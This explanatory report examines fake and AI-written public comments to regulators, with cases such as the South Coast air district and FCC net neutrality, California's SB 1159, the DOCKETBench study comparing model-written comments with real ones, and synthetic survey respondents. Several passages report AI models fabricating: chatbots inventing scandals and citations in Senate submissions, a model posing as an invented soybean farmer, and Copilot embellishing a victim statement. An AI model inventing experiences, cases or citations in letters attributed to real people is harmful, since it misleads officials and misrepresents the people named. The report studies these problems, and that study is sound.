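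Months later, the *Los Angeles Times* used public records to trace more than 20,000 of the opposing emails to CiviClick. The board usually gets only a handful of comments on an agenda item, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's version of the investigation. Staff had already become suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

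The district's cybersecurity team then wrote to some of the named senders to ask whether they had sent a comment or allowed someone else to. Takemura reports that the team contacted 172 people, alongside an emailed account from a district spokesperson. Planning Magazine, also relying on a spokesperson, gives the number as "roughly 175", which looks like the same figure rounded. Both report that five people replied, of whom two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them.

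If those three people are right, somebody sent letters to a public agency in their names without permission, which would be serious even if it happened only three times. But five replies are too few to conclude that 60 per cent of the 20,000 emails were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would allow a true share anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They probably weren't random, because people who discover that a stranger has used their name have a stronger reason to reply than those who wrote willingly. Some who denied writing may have clicked a button on a campaign page months earlier and forgotten it. Any invented email addresses would have produced no replies. The district itself said that it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

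A check eight years earlier shows how much a larger sample helps. InvestmentNews' *Fake comments hit regulators seeking input on proposed rules* (2017) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* and a research company surveyed 345 people whose names were on comments about an earlier Labor Department rule for financial advisers. Fifty replied, and 20 of them said they had not posted the comment. That is 40 per cent, with a margin of error running from roughly 26 to 55 per cent, which is narrow enough to suggest a widespread problem among people who answer such surveys. But nearly 300 people did not respond, and nobody knows what they would have said.

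The evidence that AI wrote the South Coast letters is weaker still. CiviClick has advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and its website offers AI help with writing messages. Clevinger told the *Los Angeles Times* and Takemura that the company did not use these tools in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly skeptical of this denial. The headline in *Government Technology* calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. An ordinary mail-merge program could have produced every oddity the staff found.

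CiviClick may not have been the only company involved. Groups that had supported the rules built a website, Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where residents can look for comments in their own names. It attributes most of its entries to bulk submissions by political firms, and names CiviClick and Swing Strategies, a Sacramento company. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (March 2026) published a call by state legislators for the attorney general to find out who was responsible. An investigator with access to CiviClick's records could check whether each letter matches a click or reply from the person named on it, which would settle much that a survey of residents can't.

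It's also hard to know how much the emails affected the vote. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink says they made "the ultimate difference". But he also says that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The local US Attorney had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people took part in the June meeting, many of them worried about costs. The board might have voted no even without the emails, but only two votes separated the sides, so a modest influence could have changed the outcome.

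### Stolen names, invented people and hidden sponsors

People often call these campaigns "fake comments", a term that covers three different wrongs: using a real person's name without consent, inventing a person, and hiding that one sponsor organised letters that look independent. A campaign may involve only one of these, and each harms different people.

Using someone's name without permission wrongs that person, whether or not the comment affects the rule. Two county commissioners in North Carolina received emails supporting a gas pipeline that seemed to come from constituents. When the commissioners replied, the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Takemura reports that CiviClick is also facing scrutiny over its part in those emails. The named person may suffer even if the comment expresses her view, because she had a right to decide whether to say it in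 public, and her neighbours or employer may now hold her to it.

In August 2026, Bloomberg examined the nearly 12,000 comments supporting the retirement rule and found some in the names of people who had died, and so could not have consented, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). Its reporters tried to reach dozens of the other named commenters, and in five cases people said that they or their relatives had not sent the comment. The supporting comments apparently copied five templates word for word, while the roughly 30,000 opposing comments gave details such as a city or an email address. More than two dozen firms and groups that supported the rule told Bloomberg they had no information about who was behind the campaigns.

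We can't estimate how many of the 12,000 were unauthorised from five denials among dozens of attempted contacts, for the same reasons as at South Coast. Bloomberg's findings also include no evidence that a language model was used. Someone could have produced them all with five fixed templates and a list of names, and a rule that dealt only with AI would then miss this case.

When a commenter is invented, there is no real person who could complain, but the letter still misleads the official and makes real commenters' evidence look less reliable. If the city checks the letter from the wheelchair user on the fourth floor and finds that no such tenant exists, officials may doubt the next letter about a missing lift, even if it is true.

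Sponsors can also hide behind real people. Another air district, in the San Francisco Bay Area, was considering when to enforce a rule that would phase out gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that at least 85 of the letters the district received were sent by a software company that the Bay Area Council, a business group, was paying. Chevron, an oil company that belongs to the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the Council was campaigning on the rule. The Council would not say what the money was for, so the donation doesn't prove that Chevron paid for the letters. Takemura adds that ten people named as senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* they had sent nothing. If so, their names were stolen as well. But even if every resident had signed willingly, officials would still have needed to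 know who was paying the company to judge whether dozens of homeowners had independently reached the same worry.

The largest known case involved all three wrongs, and it happened before language models could write a convincing letter. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, which required internet providers to treat all lawful traffic alike. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

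About 8.5 million comments came from a campaign that the broadband industry funded to show public support for repealing net neutrality rules. The campaign paid lead generators, companies that collect people's details by offering rewards such as gift cards and prize draws, to sign up supporters. Most of these companies copied names from lists they already had or had bought, and claimed that those people had agreed. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but three of the lead generators paid more than $4 million in penalties. A 19-year-old college student also used software to send about 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under made-up names.

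The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. It said it had not relied on the huge number of near-identical comments that merely expressed support or opposition. If so, the forgeries had little effect on the FCC's legal reasoning, but they made it impossible to use the docket as evidence of what Americans wanted. Each side could also point to the other's fakes. The case shows that people can fake public support on a very large scale without AI. But the student's comments were repetitive, so investigators could group them by their wording.

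### What language models added

Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether an agency would notice AI-written comments that weren't copies of one another. In October 2019 the federal government was taking comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on comments about similar requests from other states, then used a program to submit 1,001 of the generated comments through the official website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. He then told the officials what he had done and asked them to withdraw the comments.

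Weiss also showed people a mix of his AI-written comments and real ones and asked which were which. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss was a student working alone, with a model that is primitive by current standards. His experiment didn't test whether false comments change an agency's decision, because he had them removed before the agency decided.

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent more than 30,000 emails about policy on guns, abortion, policing, education, taxes and health care to over 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, wrote the rest. If legislators could recognise machine writing, they should have answered it much less often, but the overall response rates differed by less than two percentage points. On three of the six topics,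 the difference was not statistically significant.

A reply doesn't show that a legislator was persuaded, because legislative offices answer much of their mail with standard letters, and a junior staff member may have sent a thank-you without reading to the end. The legislators also had no reason in 2020 to suspect that a program might be writing to them. Officials may be warier now, but the models have improved more than enough to make up for that. Machine-written letters that pass for real may still not say what real residents would have said, and neither experiment tested this.

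### People who need help to write

The retirement comments also show who can usually produce arguments that an agency must answer. Gibson Dunn's list of substantial supporters includes investment firms that together manage more than $13 trillion, the main trade associations for private equity and insurance, and professors at Harvard and Yale. It also includes the president of a union local in Toledo, Ohio, who explained that newly hired General Motors workers no longer receive a traditional pension and depend almost entirely on accounts of this kind. A worker there who disagreed with him would have had to find the notice, understand the six factors, and connect them to her own savings before the deadline.

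A chat assistant can do for her much of what a lawyer or policy officer does for the trade associations. It can explain the proposal in plain language, in Spanish or Portuguese if she prefers, and ask what happened when she last tried to move her money. It can tell her that the department will probably learn more from that experience than from a statement that she is strongly opposed. It can then write her answer in clear English for her to check. This help lets her speak for herself. Without it, she might sign a form letter, which staff will add to a pile, or write nothing.

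Many people already use language models to help write complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a process similar to commenting on proposed rules. The bureau takes complaints from the public about banks, lenders and credit agencies. Liang and colleagues, in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), examined 687,241 of these complaints and estimated that by late 2024 a language model had helped write about 18 per cent of the text. Their method compares word patterns across many documents, so it can estimate a share without identifying which complaints involved AI. Use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had college degrees. That pattern fits ordinary consumers looking for help better than lawyers or lobbyists, although some of the text may come from companies that file complaints for their customers.

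Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim studied more than 820,000 complaints to the same bureau and found that those a detection tool flagged as likely AI-written were more likely to win some relief from the financial company. People who use AI may differ from others in ways that also help them succeed, so the researchers also ran experiments, which supported the idea that a model's editing makes a complaint more persuasive. A complaint differs from a comment on a rule because it concerns the writer's own account and the company can check it. But people have much the same trouble writing both, and those who have it are often the people a rule will affect most.

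Their gain creates some extra work for the agency. Staff can group form letters, so the 43,000 on the retirement rule reduce to a handful of arguments. If a model had reworded each one, someone would have to read them all in case one contained a new point. At two minutes a letter, that is more than 1,400 hours, or about 36 working weeks for one person. Staff might spend those weeks on something better, and delaying a rule also affects the people waiting for its protection.

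Agencies can reduce this burden by using AI themselves. Software that groups comments by meaning as well as wording could put reworded letters together, and an agency needs to answer a significant point only once, however many people make it. But the software could also group the wheelchair user's letter with others "against shorter notice", and the agency might then miss the point about the lift. Staff would have to read samples from each group and look especially for comments that fit badly. AI is also little help in checking whether a described event took place.

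Genuine comments add to the workload too, but the procedure was designed to handle them. If AI let 10,000 more savers describe real problems with their accounts, the department would have more to read but would also know more, whereas it would learn nothing from 10,000 invented savers. This is a good reason to judge AI help by whether an identified person endorses the letter, not to discourage AI writing in general. Software that tries to detect AI text would be at least as likely to flag the tenant's translated letter as the consultant's.

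### What agencies and legislators have done

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed these problems before ChatGPT existed. Its Recommendation 2021-1 deals separately with mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments falsely attributed to people who did not send them. It suggests that agencies consider software that groups duplicates and tools that check that a person is submitting the comment. It also suggests letting people who find a false comment in their name ask the agency to remove the name or take the comment out of public view. This gives them some remedy, but only after they discover the comment. Agencies could help people discover false comments by sending a confirmation to every address they receive. In 2026, the conference requested comments on how agencies process public comments.

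Stronger checks would catch more fraud but also discourage more people from commenting. The South Coast district has considered a secure portal and a system to verify that a human is behind every submission. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that online comments brought in people with disabilities, caring duties or shift work, and that demands for personal data may drive some of them away. She suggests asking only for something small, such as a ZIP code, but a company with half a million addresses could easily supply one. If the company used stolen names, a confirmation email would be harder to get past, provided the agency had the person's real email address and not one the campaign had supplied.

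California has gone further, with a law that Cabaldon introduced and the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0 and the Senate by 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) provides that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on rulemaking, open meetings and public records. It also forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person submitted information to a government agency or otherwise engaged with one.

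An analysis for the California State Assembly records that two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would obstruct participation without doing much about fraud. The analysis proposed amendments to protect people's own use of AI, and the final law does this in most of the procedures it covers. A person may use AI to take part, including as an assistive technology, as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with what one person would ordinarily do. The tenant's letter is plainly protected, but the law gives no number, so it's less clear how many letters a retired activist could send in a week and still be protected.

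The ban fits the heating consultant's case because he would be using AI to make the city believe that 5,000 tenants had written. It would probably cover both stolen names and invented people, provided that a prosecutor could prove the use of AI and the sender's knowledge. That could be difficult in a case like South Coast, where the company denies using AI. The ban wouldn't cover someone who pasted dead people's names under five templates written without AI, even though the false claim to the agency would be the same. It also wouldn't cover hidden sponsorship, because a sponsor who pays for letters that real residents knowingly approve isn't lying about who took part. To address that, a state could require anyone who organises comments in bulk to name the client who is paying, whether or not AI wrote any of them.

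## Whether AI-written comments say what affected people say

A letter can carry a real signature and name its sponsor, and still make points the signer would never have raised. An official reading it can't tell, because they don't know what the signer would have written without a model. In the United States, people have commented on thousands of proposed federal rules, so researchers can make a rough comparison by giving a model the same proposals and checking whether it raises the same points.

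### From 42 million comments to 558 tests

For DOCKET, Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with the proposals and the final rules. But about 30.6 million of the comments went to the FCC, many during the net neutrality fight, in which most comments were fake. The researchers have not yet matched the FCC's comments to its rules, and their analysis draws mainly on about 8.3 million comments to other agencies.

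Software first groups near-identical comments, so that some 98,000 copies of one letter about national monuments count once. A language model then breaks each remaining comment into claims, short statements that each make one point. An American Civil Liberties Union comment on a government database about "insider threats" yielded five claims, including that the proposal could stop people from seeing or correcting their own records. Another model breaks each proposed rule into provisions, each stating one thing that somebody must, may or must not do.

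A search program finds claims and provisions with similar meanings, a second program scores the pairs, and GPT-5-mini judges whether the likely ones match. When the researchers tested such a judge on matches that people had already established, it agreed with only 67 per cent of them because it rejected pairs that took opposite sides. Instructing it to count opposing pairs as matches raised the figure to 96 per cent.

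Particular points in a comment matter because they can end up in the final rule. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace it could activate on any weekday. A commenter pointed out that it would be used on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule limited it to 36. In a sample of 1,000 matched pairs of comments and provisions, a model classed 13.8 per cent as cases where the final rule took wording directly from the comment.

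DOCKETBench, the test that Spangher and colleagues built from this record, covers 558 dockets, each holding the documents and comments for one rulemaking. Together they contain 43,371 distinct human claims. A model receives the provisions and must predict the claims real commenters would make. For each prediction, software finds up to three of the most similar human claims in the same docket. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, then labels each of those claims as making the same point as the prediction, a related one, a different one or an opposing one.

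The "same" labels are used to calculate two scores. Precision is the share of the model's claims that at least one person also made, and recall is the share of people's claims that the model also made. If a model predicts ten objections to the city's heating proposal and tenants raised two of them, its precision is 20 per cent. If tenants raised eight objections in total, its recall is 25 per cent.

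### Familiar letters, unfamiliar points

The researchers also had models write whole comments, then compared their framing (such as arguing from the cost to small businesses) and style (such as citing market trends or attaching documents) with the framing and style of real comments. The table gives each model's precision with a plain prompt.

| Model | Claims people also made | Framing people also used | Style people also used |
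|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 71.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 78.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 81.9% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 73.1% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 73.0% | 68.5% |

Between 18 and 30 per cent of the claims matched something a person had said, while framing and style matched 65 to 82 per cent of the time. This combination is misleading because readers use style to judge where a letter came from. An official who has read hundreds of genuine comments will recognise the tone and the structure of the argument, and may reasonably assume that the objections are typical too, although most are not. Among the three OpenAI models, the more capable ones sounded more like real commenters but were slightly less likely to make the points those commenters made.

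The gap is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Many comments will fit a description as broad as "argues from cost", whereas a claim matches only if it makes the same point about the same rule. The prompt for whole comments also included instructions to cite evidence, refer to statutes and propose alternatives, which accounts for some of the resemblance. A human commenter sometimes says things that nobody else says, so even a perfect imitator wouldn't score 100 per cent on claims. Spangher and colleagues don't give a precision score for a human commenter, which would have made the 18 per cent much easier to interpret.

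Between 55 and 63 per cent of the models' claims were on a topic that people had raised but made a point that none of them had made. Another 8 to 17 per cent had no similar human claim. The models' claims usually addressed the subject of a rule, but much less often identified what bothered people about it.

### Whose side the models take

A model might make few of the same points as unions, say, but still agree with them where the two overlap. To test this, Spangher and colleagues divide the pairs that make the same point by all the pairs that make the same or an opposing point:

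agreement = same / (same + opposing)

Suppose the judge compares claims from a model with claims from a caretakers' union in 20 pairs. It labels three pairs as the same, five as opposing, and twelve as related or different. Agreement is 3 / (3 + 5), or 0.375. The formula ignores the other twelve pairs, so a model can score highly even when almost none of its claims match the group's.

With plain prompts, the highest agreement between a model and a group of commenters was 0.68. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B reached it with government commenters such as state agencies, and GPT-5 reached it with industry. The lowest was 0.26, between Llama-3.3-70B and labour unions. Overall agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.66 for the models, against 0.75 when the researchers compared randomly chosen human commenters with others on the same rule. The paper's abstract describes 0.68 and 0.26 as shares of each group's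 claims, which is too strong because only 21 to 33 per cent of the models' claims entered the calculation.

Spangher and colleagues estimate that subject matter accounts for about half of the gap with unions. Three-quarters of union claims concerned safety, compared with 14 per cent of other groups' claims, and model output tended to oppose safety arguments whoever made them. Models also produced arguments on both sides of the same point more often when it came from a union than when it came from another group.

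Other people also disagree with unions, so the models' disagreement doesn't by itself show a bias against workers. When the researchers ran a similar comparison using human claims from other rules at the same agency, those claims agreed with union claims 14 per cent of the time and with other groups' claims 23 to 36 per cent of the time. The researchers write in the main text that models go further than people do, but after a closer examination in the appendix they conclude that on these comparisons models don't, and that they take roughly the position of the median commenter. A model that takes that position is still poorly suited to writing a union's letter, because unions comment partly to say what the median commenter won't.

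### Opposition and experience go missing

Only 5.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's claims opposed a provision outright, compared with 30.4 per cent of human claims, while 85.9 per cent were requests for a modification, compared with 43.8 per cent. Few of its claims expressed support. Procedural reasons, such as complaints that a term was unclear, made up 60.3 per cent of its claims, compared with 15.7 per cent of human claims. Arguments from values such as fairness made up 4.5 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent, and arguments from experience 0.8 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent.

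In the heating case, a model with these habits would write a comment requesting a definition of "notice" and rules for how landlords must deliver it. Many tenants would want the city to keep the fourteen days unchanged. An official who relied on the model would prepare to discuss the drafting and then meet people who opposed the whole proposal.

Models also spread their comments more evenly across a docket. They commented on 78 to 99 per cent of its provisions, while the human commenters together addressed 46 per cent. People concentrate on the few provisions that would change their lives or businesses, which helps an agency see what matters most to them in a way that an evenly spread list of objections does not.

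### Why personas find more but know no more

Researchers often try to fix such problems with persona prompts. Spangher and colleagues gave each model seven roles in turn, including a union, a company and an affected individual, then pooled the results. Recall rose by 12 to 27 percentage points, but precision changed by no more than 2.2.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5-mini made about 26,000 claims and covered 40 per cent of what people had said. With seven personas, it made about 84,000 and covered 59 per cent, since making three times as many claims gives more chances to match. Its precision stayed just under 20 per cent, and more than 69,000 of the claims it made with personas matched nobody's. Llama-3.3-70B is an exception, since its coverage rose by 12 points although it wrote only about half as many claims, so the personas themselves may sometimes help a little.

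AI-written comments might still suit the planner who wants a list of possible objections. GPT-5 with personas covered 60 per cent of human claims, and she may not mind reading some irrelevant ones to find an objection she had missed. She can't tell from the list which fifth of the objections are real, but if she uses it to decide what to ask tenants about, they can tell her. In a letter presented as a tenant's own, every wrong guess misstates what that tenant thinks.

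Models given a persona, such as a union, also showed little sign of knowing what that group cares about. Their comments matched those of the persona's own group only 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 1.03 to 1.07 times for other groups. The persona did change which side a model took. GPT-5 agreed with union claims 76 per cent of the time when writing as a government body and 51 per cent when writing as an individual.

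An earlier version of the research included a figure called "representation lift", which seemed to show how far models over- or under-represented each group. It divided a group's share of the matched claims by its share of all comments. Spangher and colleagues have since withdrawn the figure because it also depended on the size of the dockets each group writes to. For example, a small docket might have 20 human claims, ten of them from unions, and a large one 180 claims, none from unions. If a model matches ten claims at random in each, about five of its 20 matches will be union claims, or 25 per cent, although unions made only 5 per cent of the claims overall. This gives unions a lift of five even though the matches were random within each docket.

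Real union claims cluster in small dockets, many of them about aircraft safety. When the researchers compared matches with what chance would produce inside each docket, every group averaged between 0.97 and 1.04, where 1 means proportionate. This corrected result is hard to reconcile with the paper's closing statement that models mostly repeat government and industry claims and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. It suggests that models miss most of what every group says, at about the same rate for each.

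### How much weight the scores can bear

In *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency, AI models did most of the labelling, including deciding whether two claims made the same point. The paper cites recent work arguing that such labels need their own validation, and Spangher and colleagues did some checks. A person who judged 52 pairs without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with the model on 86.5 per cent. A broader check of other steps found 97 of 102 labels correct, but the checker could see the model's answer, which makes agreement more likely.

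The "opposing" label is the least reliable. Four other AI judges confirmed it only 18 to 33 per cent of the time, and labelled most of the remaining pairs as related. Since that label is half of the agreement formula's denominator, an agreement score such as 0.26 could change a lot with a different judge. Two other judges also found the lowest agreement with unions, so that pattern is more reliable than any single score. But they did not rank the models in the same order, so GPT-5's relatively high score of 0.61 with unions isn't good evidence that newer models treat unions better.

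The models are also older than today's best, and the researchers ran GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on a low reasoning setting, with simple prompts. Better models may well be more accurate about what particular groups want. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since precision did not improve from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, but the comparison covers only three models from one company.

Finally, the benchmark compares models with people who commented, and most affected people never do. A claim that no commenter made might still be what a home-care worker on night shifts would have said if she had heard about the rule. Low precision therefore shows that many of a model's claims don't appear in the record, but not that those claims are wrong. The record may also include comments that people wrote with AI, which the researchers had no way to remove.

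### Invented lives, cases and citations

GPT-5-mini almost never argued from experience when asked for a list of claims, but models asked for a whole letter made up experiences, such as the shift cuts at the biodiesel plant. Giving them facts didn't stop this. In one variant, GPT-5-mini received evidence from real comments before it wrote about the renewable fuel rule. It still introduced itself as a soybean farmer who had long belonged to a rural credit union, and it cited a company's actual production figures, which make the invented farmer easier to believe.

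With a plain prompt, the model cited a statute in 1 per cent of its claims, compared with 15.9 per cent of human claims. When instructed to argue from law, it cited a statute in 85.8 per cent of its claims and a court case in 40.4 per cent. Spangher and colleagues think these citations are likely to be invented, and an agency's lawyers would have to look up each one to find out.

In 2023, a group of Australian accounting academics submitted false AI-generated claims to a Senate inquiry into the big consulting firms. One of them, James Guthrie of Macquarie University, had used Google's Bard chatbot for research, and it invented scandals, according to Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal*. *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* describes one fabricated case study, in which a firm advised National Australia Bank on a scheme to defraud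 its customers. The Senate published the submission under parliamentary privilege, which generally protects such documents from defamation claims. The academics apologised without reservation.

The firms' critics were real people with a serious argument for tighter regulation, and nobody had forged their names. The false cases still harmed the firms and gave them an easy way to discredit those critics. In what may be the same episode, Senator Richard Colbeck told a hearing that a joint committee had received a submission containing false information from AI, and asked whether committee staff had the capacity to check such documents. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reports that Parliament had to withdraw the submission after putting it online.

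According to the Parliament of Australia, the remit of a later Senate inquiry into misinformation about climate change and energy included astroturfing and generative AI. The inquiry also received AI-generated falsehoods. *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026) describes submissions from a campaign group, Rainforest Reserves Australia, that cited wind farms and articles that do not exist. RenewEconomy's *Sloppy, misleading and funded by whom?* reports that senators questioned the group about fictitious references in its campaign against a $1 billion wind farm in Queensland. The Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and Additional Information* lists the group's submission together with replies from researcher Robert Brulle and the Australian Conservation Foundation, under its heading for people responding to adverse comments about them.

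The invented details that people discover in AI-written comments are probably the easiest to check rather than the most common. If a comment mentions a wind farm that doesn't exist, a committee can look for it on a map, but it would have far more trouble disproving an invented account of a cold night in a fourth-floor flat.

### Asking the person first

If someone types "write a strong letter from a disabled tenant against the heating change", the prompt gives the model no details about a real tenant, so it can either write a general argument or make up a tenant's experiences. A tool could instead begin with questions for the tenant about what happened the last time the heating failed, where she went, and what she wants the city to do. The letter then wouldn't need to include anything she didn't mention, such as a hospital visit.

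DOCKETBench didn't test questioning over several turns, which Spangher and colleagues name as one of the approaches that might do better than their short prompts. In their nearest test, giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules raised its precision from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent, more than any persona did, but lowered its recall from 37.8 to 28.6 per cent. They infer that models need information more than instructions. This supports asking people only indirectly, because the facts came from strangers' comments rather than the signer's own account. The experiments on consumer complaints are also of limited help, because editing can make a complaint more persuasive whether or not it still says what the writer meant.

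Drafting from an interview can also misrepresent a tenant. A question such as "Did the cold affect your health?" suggests an answer, and a tenant who wants to be helpful may give it. The model's tendency to propose modifications could cause a subtler error. If she says that the city should leave the rule alone, the model might still write a polite, well-argued draft that contradicts her by proposing seven days' notice "as a reasonable compromise". The habits DOCKETBench found may not carry over to drafting from an interview, but they are the obvious ones to look for.

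An English criminal case shows that giving a model real testimony doesn't prevent embellishment. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim's statement designed "to achieve the highest sentence" and to make a judge weep. Copilot had the mother's own words, but the officer had told it to optimise for something other than what she meant. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting, the Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

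Researchers could test interview-first tools directly and fairly cheaply by interviewing tenants, having the tool draft their letters, and asking each tenant to sort every claim into things she said, things she didn't say but believes, and things she would remove. They could then compare the results with those for letters drafted from a prompt alone. The claims a tenant believes but didn't say would need the most attention, since people may accept a sentence because it sounds official. Asking tenants to explain these claims in their own words a week later would help show whether they had adopted the point or only accepted the wording.

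## AI stand-ins for survey respondents

Most tenants will never write to the city about the heating rule, even if a chat assistant makes it easy. To learn what tenants in general think, officials would normally run a survey, which means choosing people who didn't volunteer and persuading them to answer. Synthetic respondents, which are AI models that answer in people's place, are meant to produce the same percentages in an afternoon. Researchers can test these stand-ins unusually directly by comparing a model's answers, one by one, with those of thousands of real people who have already answered the same questions.

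### From a population to a percentage

Suppose the planner wants to know what share of tenants oppose three days' notice. She uses housing records to draw up perhaps 1,000 profiles with the same mix of ages, incomes and household types as the city's tenants. Each profile becomes a persona prompt. Some researchers use only a few traits, but Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave models 31 attributes of one real person, including household size, health and how much they valued having a good time. A program then sends each persona the question with its answer options and records the reply. The planner adds up the replies, and if her profiles include too few pensioners, she gives each pensioner's answer more weight, as a pollster would.

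She also has to make choices that don't show in the final percentage. She can ask the model for a single answer or for the probability of each option, and she has to choose the order of the options. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), reversing that order changed about 10 per cent of two Claude models' answers to US survey questions, while repeating the same prompt changed 1 to 3 per cent. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models against a US election survey and found severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Two honest researchers could therefore get noticeably different estimates of public opinion from the same model.

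Adding synthetic respondents also improves accuracy less than the sample size suggests. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three points because each person adds something the pollster didn't know. The planner's 1,000 personas all draw on one model, so an error in the model about tenants affects every relevant answer. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, and the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result, but the arithmetic would be much the same for anyone.

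### Four ways for the answers to be right

A synthetic survey can match the public's overall average, the differences between groups, the spread of opinion within a group, or each individual's answers. The invented result below matches the overall average exactly.

| Tenants | Share of all tenants | Really opposed | Opposed in the synthetic survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 40% | 55% | 40% |
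| 35 to 64 | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 65% | 85% |
| Everyone | 100% | 59% | 59% |

The survey is wrong about every age group, but the errors cancel in the bottom row, so anyone who checked only that row would call the method accurate. The planner would read down the last column and see a 45-point gap between young and old tenants, when the real gap is 10 points. She might then hold her only public meeting in a retirement block.

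A model could get each group's overall result right and still misrepresent how much its members disagree. If older tenants give the proposal an average rating of 3 out of 10, nearly all of them may have chosen 3, or many may have chosen 1 and a few 8. A model could also reproduce that spread but attribute the opinions to the wrong people. That error matters little in a poll, but a great deal if a company sells the model as a "digital twin" of a particular customer or tenant.

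### How the dispute began

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 backstories based on real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. Sleegers, in *AI-generated survey data*, reports that the simulated votes correlated 0.90 to 0.94 with the real ones across three elections (1 would be a perfect match). The backstories included people's party and ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, point out that the correlation was about 0.02 for political independents in 2020.

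Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with human answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center questions. Models tuned with human feedback were closest to Americans who were liberal, well educated, better off and not religious. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that models' answers had reasonable averages but varied too little. They also used these answers to estimate how traits such as age relate to opinions. Tigre and Souto report that 48 per cent of these estimates differed significantly from the human ones, and that about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warned that models flatten identity groups. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of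 Synthetic Research*, explain this flattening as reducing a group's diversity to one representative position.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the encouraging ones are mostly about totals and the discouraging ones are about the details behind those totals. The findings also come from models that are now old, so it was reasonable to expect newer ones to do better.

### Averages often come close

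*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to imitate the 2,012 Singapore participants in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. The model received 14 facts about each person and answered eight questions on immigration and 19 on ethics. The paper compared "slow" sampling, which splits the questionnaire into separate requests, with "fast" sampling, which sends it all at once. Fast sampling took 3 seconds per respondent instead of 20 and cost half as much. It was also slightly more accurate, with averages off by 0.37 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary) instead of 0.40.

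Lam and colleagues describe these averages as moderately faithful, but they favour fast sampling only in comparison with slow, since both understate how much people differ. Some averages were far off. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, the Singaporeans gave divorce an average of 4.14, while the fast sample gave it 6.24. For benefit fraud, the Singaporeans averaged 2.51 and the fast sample 1.00, so practically every synthetic Singaporean must have chosen "never justifiable". Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports the same problem from a Pew Research Center test, in which synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal.

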